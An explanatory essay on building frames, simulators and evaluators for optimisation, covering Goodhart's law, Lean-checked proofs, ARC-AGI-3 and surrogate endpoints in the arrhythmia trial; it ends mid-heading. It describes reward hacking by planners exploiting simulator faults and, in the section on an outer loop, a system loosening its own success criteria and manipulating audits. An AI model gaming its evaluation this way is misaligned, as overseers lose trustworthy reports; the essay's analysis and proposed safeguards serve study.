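# Building Frames, Simulators and Evaluators for Hard Real-World Problems Without Optimising the Wrong Proxy

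## The question and its parts

AI systems get better at a task largely through practice. Engineers let a system make many attempts, score each one, and adjust the system so that the kinds of attempt that scored well become more common. A finished system can also search for a single good answer by producing thousands of candidate proofs, programs or delivery routes and keeping whichever scores best. Both uses need a precisely stated problem, attempts that take few resources, and a way to score each attempt without a person having to think about it.

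Mathematics and programming already have most of this, but hospitals, companies, schools and ministries mostly don't, and it is an open question whether anyone can build it for them. Another worry is that a system searching hard for a high score may find one that has little to do with what people wanted. Grant Harvey put the question in terms of frames, simulators and evaluators in a May 2026 essay.

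Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argued in November 2025 that the best predictor of whether AI will do a task well is whether a machine can verify the result (reposted in Willison, 2025). He said the setting has to be resettable (a new attempt can start from scratch), efficient (the system can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score the attempts).

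The question is more pressing now because search has become so strong. AI has helped to settle one of the best-known problems in mathematics, and people naturally infer that offices and hospitals come next. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote by the leader of a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate AI agents, argues that the public misreads rising benchmark scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. But strong search also makes a bad score more harmful, since a weak optimiser doesn't get far enough to do much damage.

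### An exact checker

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers thin out among the whole numbers. A proof gives the tightest possible bounds on how many primes there are up to a given size, and mathematicians had wanted one for more than 150 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. A written-out version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in it, so he released only code. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument.

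Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Like any software, the kernel can have bugs. But according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

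A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is the same as Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, some written by outside programmers, had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded one independently written kernel checking the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729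 declarations on which the theorems depend.

Mathematicians can therefore know that the argument is correct even though nobody has read all of it and its discoverer doesn't yet understand every part. The verdict doesn't depend on who produced the attempt or how.

There is no quick, repeatable test of whether a school is run well. A head teacher who changes the timetable cannot rerun the year under the old one to compare. Exam results arrive once a year and depend heavily on which pupils enrolled. Much of what parents hope for shows up ten or twenty years later, when the school's effect is hard to separate from everything else in a pupil's life. Parents also disagree with one another and with the ministry about what "well" means. Scoring the school on exam results alone would give an AI system something to optimise, but wouldn't establish that those results were worth optimising.

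Even in mathematics, people still have to make sure that the right question went in. The four grounds of the certification come from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, and the first of its tests is whether the statement in the code matches the theorem on paper. The post gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 with *n* = 3 is a counterexample, and the statement is trivially false. It compiles anyway. (A proof of it would not.)

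A Lean expert spots that slip at once. Others are harder to spot, because the statement of an advanced theorem can rest on thousands of lines of definitions. A Lean file may also state a different theorem from the one a reader has in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

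### The parts, in a delivery firm

Suppose a delivery firm wants satisfied customers. It has an AI system plan its drivers' rounds and scores each plan by parcels delivered per hour.

Customer satisfaction is the *target outcome*, what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it soon. Parcels per hour is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the firm uses in place of the target. The choice is understandable because the firm has the number every evening, whereas dissatisfied customers take months to leave and seldom say why.

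The *frame* is a statement of the problem that makes it possible to work on. It specifies what the firm measures (scans and hours), which actions the planner may take (the order of the stops, the loading of the vans, the minutes allowed at each door), what is left out (the weather, or whether the parcel was handed to someone or left outside) and what counts as success.

A *simulator* is a model that predicts what an action would lead to, so that the planner can test the action without taking it. The firm's simulator might be a road map with typical traffic speeds and a standard time per stop. It turns a plan into a predicted finishing time in a fraction of a second.

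The *evaluator* is whatever assigns a score to an attempt. The firm's evaluator divides parcels by hours. Elsewhere it might be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a panel of people or another AI model acting as judge. The simulator and the evaluator are often part of the same program, so they are easy to confuse, but one can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a firm's simulator can predict finishing times perfectly while its evaluator scores the wrong thing.

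*Optimisation pressure* is how hard the system searches for a high score. A manager who compares five plans applies very little, and a program that tries a million and keeps the best applies a lot. Say the score is parcels delivered per hour, and a driver delivers 160 in eight hours, which scores 20, waiting half a minute at each door for someone to answer. A plan without the waits saves 80 minutes and raises the score by 20%, to 24, but it leaves the parcels on doorsteps. The best of the manager's five sensible plans probably has less driving in it, which benefits customers too, whereas the best of a million plans very likely cuts the waits.

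This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. How soon that happens depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Even if nobody cheats, the planner might send the vans to blocks of flats first, because they deliver more parcels an hour on dense streets, and leave the villages waiting.

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. A driver who scans the whole load as delivered before leaving the depot has hacked the score. So has a planner that exploits a fault in the simulator, such as one that counts a parcel as delivered whenever the van passes within fifty metres of the house. The skipped doorbell is a borderline case that reasonable people will argue about.

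Finally, *transfer* means that a gain carries over from the setting where the system obtained it to the one where people want it. For the firm, this could fail at two points. A plan that scores 24 in the simulator may score only 21 on real streets with roadworks, and a score of 21 there may or may not make anybody happier. In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, an essay on AI for science, Moskowitz treats every such transfer as a hypothesis that may fail and that someone has to keep testing. He still considers proxies useful because they make attempts easier, and the open question for him is how much authority to give them.

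### From proofs to governance

Greg Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests for AI systems. He sorts work into seven levels, from mathematical proofs to governance, by how quickly and surely anyone can check a result.

Examples from other writers show how far apart those ends are, though they are not Kamradt's own levels. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can check a change quickly. A chemist tuning a reaction's yield in a controlled reactor can, as Moskowitz points out, specify practically every input that matters and measure the target directly, but has to run the reaction. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test on a general population. A reform of school funding might take a generation to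 show its effects, and people would probably still disagree about them.

This ordering explains much about where AI has improved fastest. The "verifier's law" in Wei's title applies the same idea to training. As a rule of thumb, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Part of the reason is that faster checks give the system more feedback. Even if each check takes 28 minutes, a single machine can complete about fifty a day, while a system that waits for exam results gets feedback once a year. Whether skill at easily checked tasks carries over to tasks that are hard to check is a separate question, and some argue that an AI practising in isolation cannot improve at real tasks at all.

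Still, this ladder is a heuristic, not a measurement, and the distance between levels isn't fixed, partly because speed and certainty don't always go together. An online shop can learn in an afternoon which of two pages sells more, but learn almost nothing about whether the buyers are glad a month later. A medical trial that counts deaths may take years, but it leaves little doubt about what it counted. It isn't obvious which belongs higher on the ladder.

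Most jobs also include tasks at several levels. Running a school, for example, involves drawing up a timetable, which a computer can check in a second for teachers booked into two rooms at once, and deciding whether to expel a fourteen-year-old, which can't be checked that way.

A task's place in the ordering can change. Wei's main practical point is that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key does this for a competition problem, and test cases with good coverage do it for code that would be tedious to read. If a task's place were fixed, there would be little reason to ask how to build evaluators for medicine or public policy.

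### Three ways to fail

If the delivery firm used its planner for six months and its customers were no happier, the search might have been too weak, the score might have been wrong, or the firm might have stated the problem wrongly. Each fault needs a different remedy, even though the customers' complaints could be identical in all three cases.

If the search was too weak, the planner missed a plan that was within the rules and better by the firm's own score. More computing power or a better model will help. The Riemann hypothesis was in this position for a century and a half. The statement and the standard of proof were right, but nobody had found the argument.

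If the score was wrong, more computing is likely to make things worse. Parcels per hour keeps rising, and so do complaints. The firm needs a different evaluator, perhaps one that includes phone calls to a sample of customers. Exact checkers can also be wrong. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of flaw that could let a false proof through. Such bugs are a good reason to run several independent checkers on anything important.

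Neither remedy helps much if the firm stated the problem wrongly. For example, parcels may sit in a warehouse for three days before anyone loads a van. Customers hate the delay, but the frame lets the planner change only the drivers' rounds, so even the best plan under an accurate score would not fix it. The same problem can occur in mathematics. OpenAI claims in one of its papers to have proved Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. According to Xena, the main theorem in the matching Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so even a flawless check of that code would not verify the conjecture itself.

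The firm can partly distinguish these faults with two tests. It can first run the search ten times longer. If the score and customer satisfaction both rise, the search was the bottleneck, but if only the score rises, the score is suspect. It can then rank a handful of very different permitted plans by asking customers directly. If the customers' answers barely differ between plans, the frame is probably at fault. The results can be ambiguous, because a search can also stall when the frame has no room for a better plan, and a firm can easily have all three faults at once.

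Moskowitz divides failures slightly differently, into insufficient search, an inadequate frame and a missing capability, where nothing yet known does the job. His example of a missing capability is PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which was hard to automate until researchers used an enzyme, from a hot-spring bacterium, that survives the repeated heating. He also counts the evaluator as part of the frame, so a wrong score and a wrongly stated problem fall under one heading. Separating them is useful in practice because the delivery firm could change its score in a week, but to bring the warehouse into the problem it would need another department's data and another manager's consent, and quite possibly a new budget.

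## Stating the problem so that it can be worked on

The delivery firm's planner could not have fixed the three-day delay in the warehouse, because whoever framed the problem had left the warehouse out. Every frame leaves things out, but a careful team chooses what to omit and lists it. When the score rises and nobody is better off, the team can then check the list for the cause.

### Writing a frame down

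Suppose a primary school wants its pupils to read better and plans to have an AI system design the lessons. The school should first state what outcome it wants and for whom. "Better reading" could mean that children can follow a science textbook at age eleven, or that they read at weekends without being told to. If the school doesn't choose between these, whoever picks the measure will make the choice unintentionally.

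Next, the school chooses a measure, such as how many words a child reads aloud correctly in a minute, which a teacher can count every week. The school also lists the actions the system may take, which might include choosing texts and grouping children but not hiring staff or shortening lunch. Then it sets a time horizon, say one school year. The horizon affects which lessons look good. Over six weeks, drilling common words will probably beat reading stories to the class, even if the stories do more for a child's vocabulary by age eleven.

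The list of omissions might include comprehension, enjoyment and the hours that reading takes from other subjects. The school can accept some of these omissions, but it should write them all down.

The last entry is the transfer hypothesis, which explains in a sentence why success inside the frame should bring the target outcome nearer. The school might write that children who read aloud fluently in June will understand more at eleven, because they no longer have to concentrate on sounding out the words. Moskowitz wants every transfer hypothesis to come with supporting evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty, the conditions under which it should hold and a plan for testing it. The school's hypothesis would be false if the lessons taught children to read words fluently without understanding them, and a teacher could check this in an afternoon by asking thirty of them what the passage was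 about.

Scientists make the same choices when they build a model. One prominent kind of "virtual cell", a computer model of how a cell responds to interference, uses measurements of RNA, the molecules that a cell copies from its active genes. It represents the cell as a set of RNA counts and leaves out the cell's layout, electrical gradients and neighbours. The allowed actions are mostly changes to genes, and the model succeeds if it predicts the new counts accurately. Moskowitz notes that biologists chose RNA partly because they already had enormous datasets of it. He still expects such models to be useful for deciding which experiments to run. But a better score means that the model predicts RNA more accurately, and it is a separate hypothesis that this also means a better understanding of cells.

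### Whether a frame can be complete

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called the simplified situation in which a person reasons about a decision a "small world", and the more detailed reality it simplifies the "grand world". In one of his examples, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. This description leaves out events that could change which option is best. The convertible is a good buy only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and neither car is a good buy if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the money. A small world is good enough if adding the missing detail wouldn't change the choice, but Jones can't be sure of that without adding some of it. Savage admitted that he had no general rules for choosing a small world and thought it might come down to judgement and experience.

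Moskowitz takes "small" to mean closed, not easy. Go is a small world because the board has edges and the rules never change, even though it has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. On this reading, a frame can be complete if people made the world it describes, as with Go or a formal proof. Otherwise, the frame is a less detailed description of something that exists independently of it.

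Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, was more optimistic. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) he listed what a well-structured problem needs, starting with a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. An architect designing a house has no such test at first. The client's brief is vague, each decision about the layout raises new requirements, and the client discovers some preferences only on seeing the drawings. At any moment, though, the architect is working on a piece small enough to be well structured. So a frame can't be complete at the start, but the solver can fill it in as the work goes on, if free to add to it. Simon saw no reason to think that AI systems would need an unknown technique to work this way.

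Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, doubted that social problems can ever be stated completely. Their *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) calls such problems "wicked". Stating one commits the planner to a kind of solution. If poverty means low income, the remedy may be cash, but if low income comes from poor schooling, the remedy is better schools, and someone else will trace it to ill health or to the local economy. Rittel and Webber add that a wicked problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. Each attempt also has consequences that nobody can undo, so a city can't build a motorway just to test the idea.

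If they are right, more work won't complete the frame for a problem like that, because the people affected disagree about what a complete frame would contain. Someone has to choose what goes in, so it makes sense to record who chose and who objected, though an architect with one satisfied client would have little need to.

Even researchers with no political quarrel can leave out something that turns out to matter. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every evaluation contains a theory of what is important, and that the theory is bound to be incomplete because nobody knows what problems the future will bring. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the field turned its attention to support vector machines, a rival method that did better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the day. Those benchmarks could not show how well neural networks would do once researchers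 had far more data and faster chips.

### The work done before a test begins

Dan Shipper runs Every, a company of about 30 people that publishes a newsletter and makes software with a lot of help from AI. In Every's *After Automation* (2026), he argues that benchmarks measure only work that a person has already framed, so we can't infer much from rising scores about whether experts will still have jobs.

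His main example comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many professions. The model acts as an auditor checking a bank's figures on financial crime for two quarters of 2024. The prompt sets a 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate for the sample size. The sample must cover every division and include any figure that moved by more than 20% between quarters and anything from five named units with past problems. The prompt also names the spreadsheet columns for the results and the tabs that the finished file should have.

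So before the model started, somebody had already decided that these figures needed checking, how much error was acceptable and where trouble was likely. Shipper calls this "smuggled intelligence". A model's score on such a task shows how well it performs once someone else has built the frame.

Shipper finds the same thing in his own benchmark, where a model has to repair a badly built program. The prompt suggests rewriting the program from first principles and hints at which part is to blame. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the spring of 2026, scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, while experienced engineers score in the high 80s or low 90s. Shipper says the model's score would fall close to zero if the prompt only asked for fixes to the recurring errors, because the model would patch them one at a time and never consider a rewrite. He says the score would rise if the prompt named the files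 to cut.

This is good evidence that part of any score is due to whoever wrote the prompt, but much weaker evidence that people will always have to write it. A test in which people frame the problem doesn't measure whether models could frame it themselves. To show that they can't, someone would have to ask models to frame problems and find that they fail.

Shipper partly concedes this. He expects his next benchmark to cover whether a rewrite is needed and how far it should go. He expects models to improve at that too, and people to then move on to whatever the new test misses. That may well happen for a while. But he also holds that models can learn any skill that someone can define clearly enough to test, and it's hard to see what result could count against that view.

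His other argument is that even a very capable AI system will pursue a goal that some person has given it. This seems true of the products that companies now sell, but it is a point about who has the authority to set goals, however skilled the system is. An AI system might pick a better sample size than the bank's auditor would, but the bank and its regulator would still decide how much a missed case of money laundering matters. In the school's case, only the choice of target outcome clearly has to stay with people. Researchers can test whether an AI system could draft the other entries.

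### Tests that hide the goal

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to such a test. At each turn the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent has to form hypotheses about what the grid represents, what its moves do and what counts as success.

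The score is the ratio of the human's number of moves to the AI's, squared, so an agent that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Beating the person earns no bonus. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people could solve every game and no leading model reached 1%. One early result fits Shipper's argument. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness (the software around a model) that people had built by hand for that game. The frame those people supplied didn't carry over to an unfamiliar game, where the model scored 0%.

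Within months, Zeng and colleagues replaced hints about individual games with a general routine. The model decides which objects and properties matter, writes its guesses about the rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far and revises it. With this routine, Claude models reached 99% on the public games in July. People still designed the routine, but the model worked out the frame for each game.

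By September some models needed even less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model invented its own shorthand for each game's rules and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In the latest results, from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when special software carries its reasoning over from one move to the next, and 70.3% in the standard set-up, where it has only the notes it chose to keep. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%. The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is forgetting. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already reported that an earlier model's score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense long histories.

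A model can now work out unstated rules and an unstated goal in a game it has never seen, which is evidence against the idea that models function only once someone has told them what matters. But a designer chose that goal, and the game lists the legal moves and confirms when the player gets the goal right. The school has no hidden correct answer to find. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world.

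Some of the improvement may also come from practice with this type of puzzle. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a private benchmark of similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness. On a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The newer models may well be different.

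In *Import AI 469*, Clark describes a harder test of the same kind, DiG-bench (Discovery in Games). It has 70 text-based games in seven tiers of difficulty. Both the rules and the objective are hidden, and 49 of the games are kept private so that models can't train on them. In August 2026 only two models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, beat anything in the top tier, with a success rate of 20%. Clark compares this with a human score of 100%, which means that at least one person has beaten each game, a lower standard than one person beating them all. He guessed that AI would match people by the middle of 2027. The August scores predate GPT-6 Astra and are probably out of date, given what happened on ARC-AGI-3 that autumn. Like ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench measures how well a player uncovers an objective that someone else has set.

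SAGA, a research system that Moskowitz cites as a close precedent for his own ideas, has an outer loop that proposes scientific objectives and turns each one into a scoring function, which is code that can be run on any candidate. Its inner loop then searches for candidates that score well. SAGA shows that a machine can write down a new objective and make it usable. To tell whether the objective was a good one, someone still has to compare the high scorers with independent evidence about the original purpose. Moskowitz lists this comparison among the things he would add.

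### "Cure ageing", link by link

Moskowitz told Claude Opus to "cure aging". The model considered several treatments, such as drugs that clear out aged cells, and concluded that the bottleneck was the lack of a fast, reliable way to test treatments, rather than the treatments themselves. It proposed an automated farm for killifish, which are small and short-lived, where machines would feed the fish, film them and measure how well they function as they age.

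This is one anecdote, and nobody has built the farm to see whether it helps. Still, the model started from two words and changed the problem from finding a drug to finding out faster which drugs work. Shipper would expect that change to come from a person.

Between the farm and the purpose lies a chain of goals, each narrower than the one before. One way to write it out is this:

| To achieve this | Work on this | Assuming that |
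|---|---|---|
| People stay healthy for longer | Slowing human ageing itself | Slower ageing delays illness and doesn't just prolong frailty |
| Slower ageing in people | Treatments that keep old killifish fit | Fish and people age in similar enough ways |
| Fitter old killifish | Higher scores on automated movement tests | The tests track health, so a stimulant wouldn't pass |
| Higher scores | Trying many treatments on a farm | The treatment isn't just making up for bad conditions in the tanks |

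If each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, all four would hold only about 24% of the time, or about 66% if each had a 90% chance. The farm can be a good idea at either number, but the assumption in the second row probably deserves the most suspicion, and it is much slower to test than the two below it. A team that perfects the fish before trying anything in mice or human tissue could spend years on an assumption that was false from the start. Moskowitz illustrates this failure with a pond of immortal killifish from which nobody has learned anything about human lifespan.

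### A loop that can replace the frame

Moskowitz calls the usual cycle of generating, scoring and improving candidates the inner loop, and he proposes an outer loop around it. The outer loop sets a frame, runs the inner loop, audits the results against better evidence and then keeps or revises the frame. Audits would run on a schedule, even when nothing looks wrong, and also when predictions and experimental results increasingly disagree, progress stalls or the candidates all begin to look alike.

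His hypothetical example is a search for a safe and lasting way to deliver gene therapy to the human heart, with the option of repeat doses. The system starts with AAVs, small viruses that can carry genes, and scores them by how active the delivered gene becomes in an animal's heart. Scores rise, but a scheduled audit then shows that the leading virus provokes a strong immune response, so the system changes the score and re-ranks everything it has already tested. Later audits show that toxicity and repeat dosing remain a problem for every AAV. Changing the score can't fix that, so the system widens the list of allowed actions and tries other carriers, including tiny fatty particles, one of which performs best.

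The outer loop would fund a few rival frames, with just enough money to produce evidence that tells them apart, and record why it dropped each of the others. It wouldn't question everything all the time, because that would use up the laboratory's budget. Moskowitz says that nobody can yet build a reliable version of this loop.

One objection to using two loops is that a strong enough optimiser could search over frames and candidates together. Moskowitz accepts that this may happen eventually, but says that for now the search would be enormous and the feedback too sparse and slow to guide it.

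The more serious objection is that a system free to revise its own success criteria will choose easy ones. When every AAV proves toxic, it could look for another carrier or decide that the toxicity threshold was too strict. Changing the threshold is easier, and there will nearly always be a plausible argument for it. The school's system, having failed to improve comprehension, might propose dropping comprehension tests because they are noisy, and the proposal would be hard to refuse because the tests are in fact noisy. If the system can also influence the audit, it can manufacture the evidence for the change.

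Moskowitz considers this perhaps the biggest engineering problem in his proposal. He would let only an authorised outside process change the ultimate purpose and the safety limits, and he would keep every change to the evaluator open to inspection. Audits would use data hidden from the system, or methods different from the evaluator's. Different parties would propose, evaluate and approve each revision. He doesn't think these measures would guarantee good behaviour.

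It should help most where outside evidence comes quickly. A laboratory can check an immune response in fresh animals within weeks, but the school would wait years to learn how its pupils read at eleven, and a bad revision could do a lot of damage in the meantime. It also matters whether a revision helps or hurts the system's current best candidate. In the heart example, the first revision moved that candidate out of first place, which one wouldn't expect if the system were making its own task easier. A revision that raises the current best candidate's score without new evidence should be checked much more carefully.

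This is a better reason than Shipper's for keeping people involved in framing. Even a system that chooses frames very well has a conflict of interest when it chooses the frame used to judge its own work. Moskowitz suggests starting with advisory systems that flag suspicious proxies and propose rival frames for scientists to choose between. He worries that the scientists may not be able to keep up once candidates and experiments arrive much faster.

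## Choosing a measure that stands in for the outcome

The primary school's transfer hypothesis, that fluent readers will later understand more, is plausible, but even a well-supported hypothesis can be wrong. In the 1980s, cardiologists had stronger grounds for trusting one of their measures than the school has for trusting fluency, yet a large trial showed that drugs which improved that measure were killing patients.

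### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start too early, in the lower chambers of the heart. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors reasoned, convincingly, that damaged tissue produces abnormal electrical activity that might trigger a fatal rhythm, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats should save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989.

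There were some grounds for doubt. A registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, notes that the only drugs of this general type that had reduced deaths after a heart attack were beta-blockers, which have many other effects. No trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit. But most of those trials were small and hadn't selected patients with frequent extra beats, so the idea had not been fairly tested.

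The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began that test in June 1987. Each patient first took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients, in whom the proxy had already improved, went on to the main comparison, where each was randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo.

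After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs should have prevented non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or nearly five extra deaths per hundred patients in less than a year. The trial of a third drug, moricizine, continued until August 1991, when it was also stopped because of excess deaths.

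Frequent extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but neither fact showed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. A better search would not have solved this because, as Moskowitz points out, a perfect optimiser would have ranked both drugs very highly.

Watching patients on the drugs could also easily have misled doctors. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Easily suppressed beats were a sign of lower risk, but without a placebo group, a doctor would probably have credited the drugs for the difference.

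### How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

In medicine, an early measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome such as survival is called a *surrogate endpoint*. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a strict standard for one. A treatment should affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the true outcome, so that a test of one is a valid test of the other.

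To make this checkable, Prentice required the surrogate to predict the outcome. He also required that, once researchers know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had tells them nothing more about the outcome. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, a simplified version is

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

In the arrhythmia trial, this would mean that patients with the same record of extra beats died at the same rate on the drugs as on placebo. If so, and if fewer beats meant a lower risk, the drug group should have had fewer deaths. It had more, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the beat count did not reflect.

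A surrogate under this definition is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. An AI system that can propose new kinds of action will often propose some for which nobody has tested its proxy.

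The standard is also very hard to meet, because researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect, and failing to find one in a small trial doesn't establish that. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, say that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but have not led to convincing claims that a surrogate is valid. They prefer to compare many trials.

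Medical researchers ask two questions about a surrogate. The first is whether patients with better surrogate values live longer, which researchers can answer from any set of patient records. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. To answer the second, researchers plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate in each trial against its effect on the outcome and calculate *R*², the share of the variation in one effect that the other accounts for. This *R*² is the square of predictive validity, with treatments as the candidates.

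The answers can be very different. Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, which sometimes leaves no cancer to find at surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had a 56% lower risk of relapse, death or a similar setback than the others. Yet the *R*² across trials was only 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer was almost no help in predicting its long-term benefit.

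Another surrogate, survival without relapse, did much better in one type of breast cancer. The effect of treatment on this measure predicted its effect on overall survival with an *R*² of 0.85, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using this surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

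Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why a surrogate might predict a patient's outcome well but a treatment's effect badly. A patient with a mild form of the disease tends to do well on both the surrogate and the outcome, whatever the treatment. A treatment may also help or harm in ways that the surrogate misses. The reason they consider most important is that doctors react to the surrogate. If the surgeon finds remaining cancer, the patient may get more aggressive treatment afterwards, which can cancel out the difference in survival. The school would have the same problem if its teachers gave extra lessons to every slow reader.

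Even a validated surrogate can stop predicting the outcome well. In advanced bowel cancer, the *R*² between treatment effects on tumour progression and on survival was 0.98 in ten early trials, when patients had few other drugs to try after the first failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the fall is probably not due to chance alone.

### The surrogate paradox

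The arrhythmia trial is an extreme case that statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment still does harm. As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. A drug greatly reduces the number of patients with frequent beats but also raises everyone's risk of death by seven percentage points through some other effect.

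| | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients without the drug | 80 of 800 die (10%) | 4 of 200 die (2%) | 84 |
| 1,000 patients on the drug | 34 of 200 die (17%) | 72 of 800 die (9%) | 106 |

In both rows, patients with few extra beats do better. If the drug had worked only by suppressing beats, there would have been 36 deaths, and it would have saved 48 lives. But the added risk causes 70 deaths, so the drug does harm overall. If the added risk had been four percentage points, it would have caused 40 deaths, and the drug would still have been worth taking. Both drugs would have the same effect on extra beats, so measuring that effect can't show which one is harmful.

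The paradox can occur without a side effect. A reading scheme might raise the speed of 80 fluent pupils by five words a minute and lower the speed of 20 struggling pupils by ten, so that average speed rises by two words a minute. But if the fluent pupils already read fast enough to follow a text, only the struggling pupils' comprehension changes, and average comprehension falls.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out:

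- People with a better surrogate do at least as well on the outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate across its whole range, and not only on average. (The reading scheme fails here.)
- Among people with the same surrogate, those who had the treatment do no worse. (The drug in the table fails here.)

Checking the last condition directly requires long-term outcomes for the new treatment, but researchers use a surrogate to avoid waiting for those outcomes. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), statisticians have partly addressed this problem by working out limits on the share of individuals for whom a good surrogate could hide harm.

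### Health costs in place of health needs

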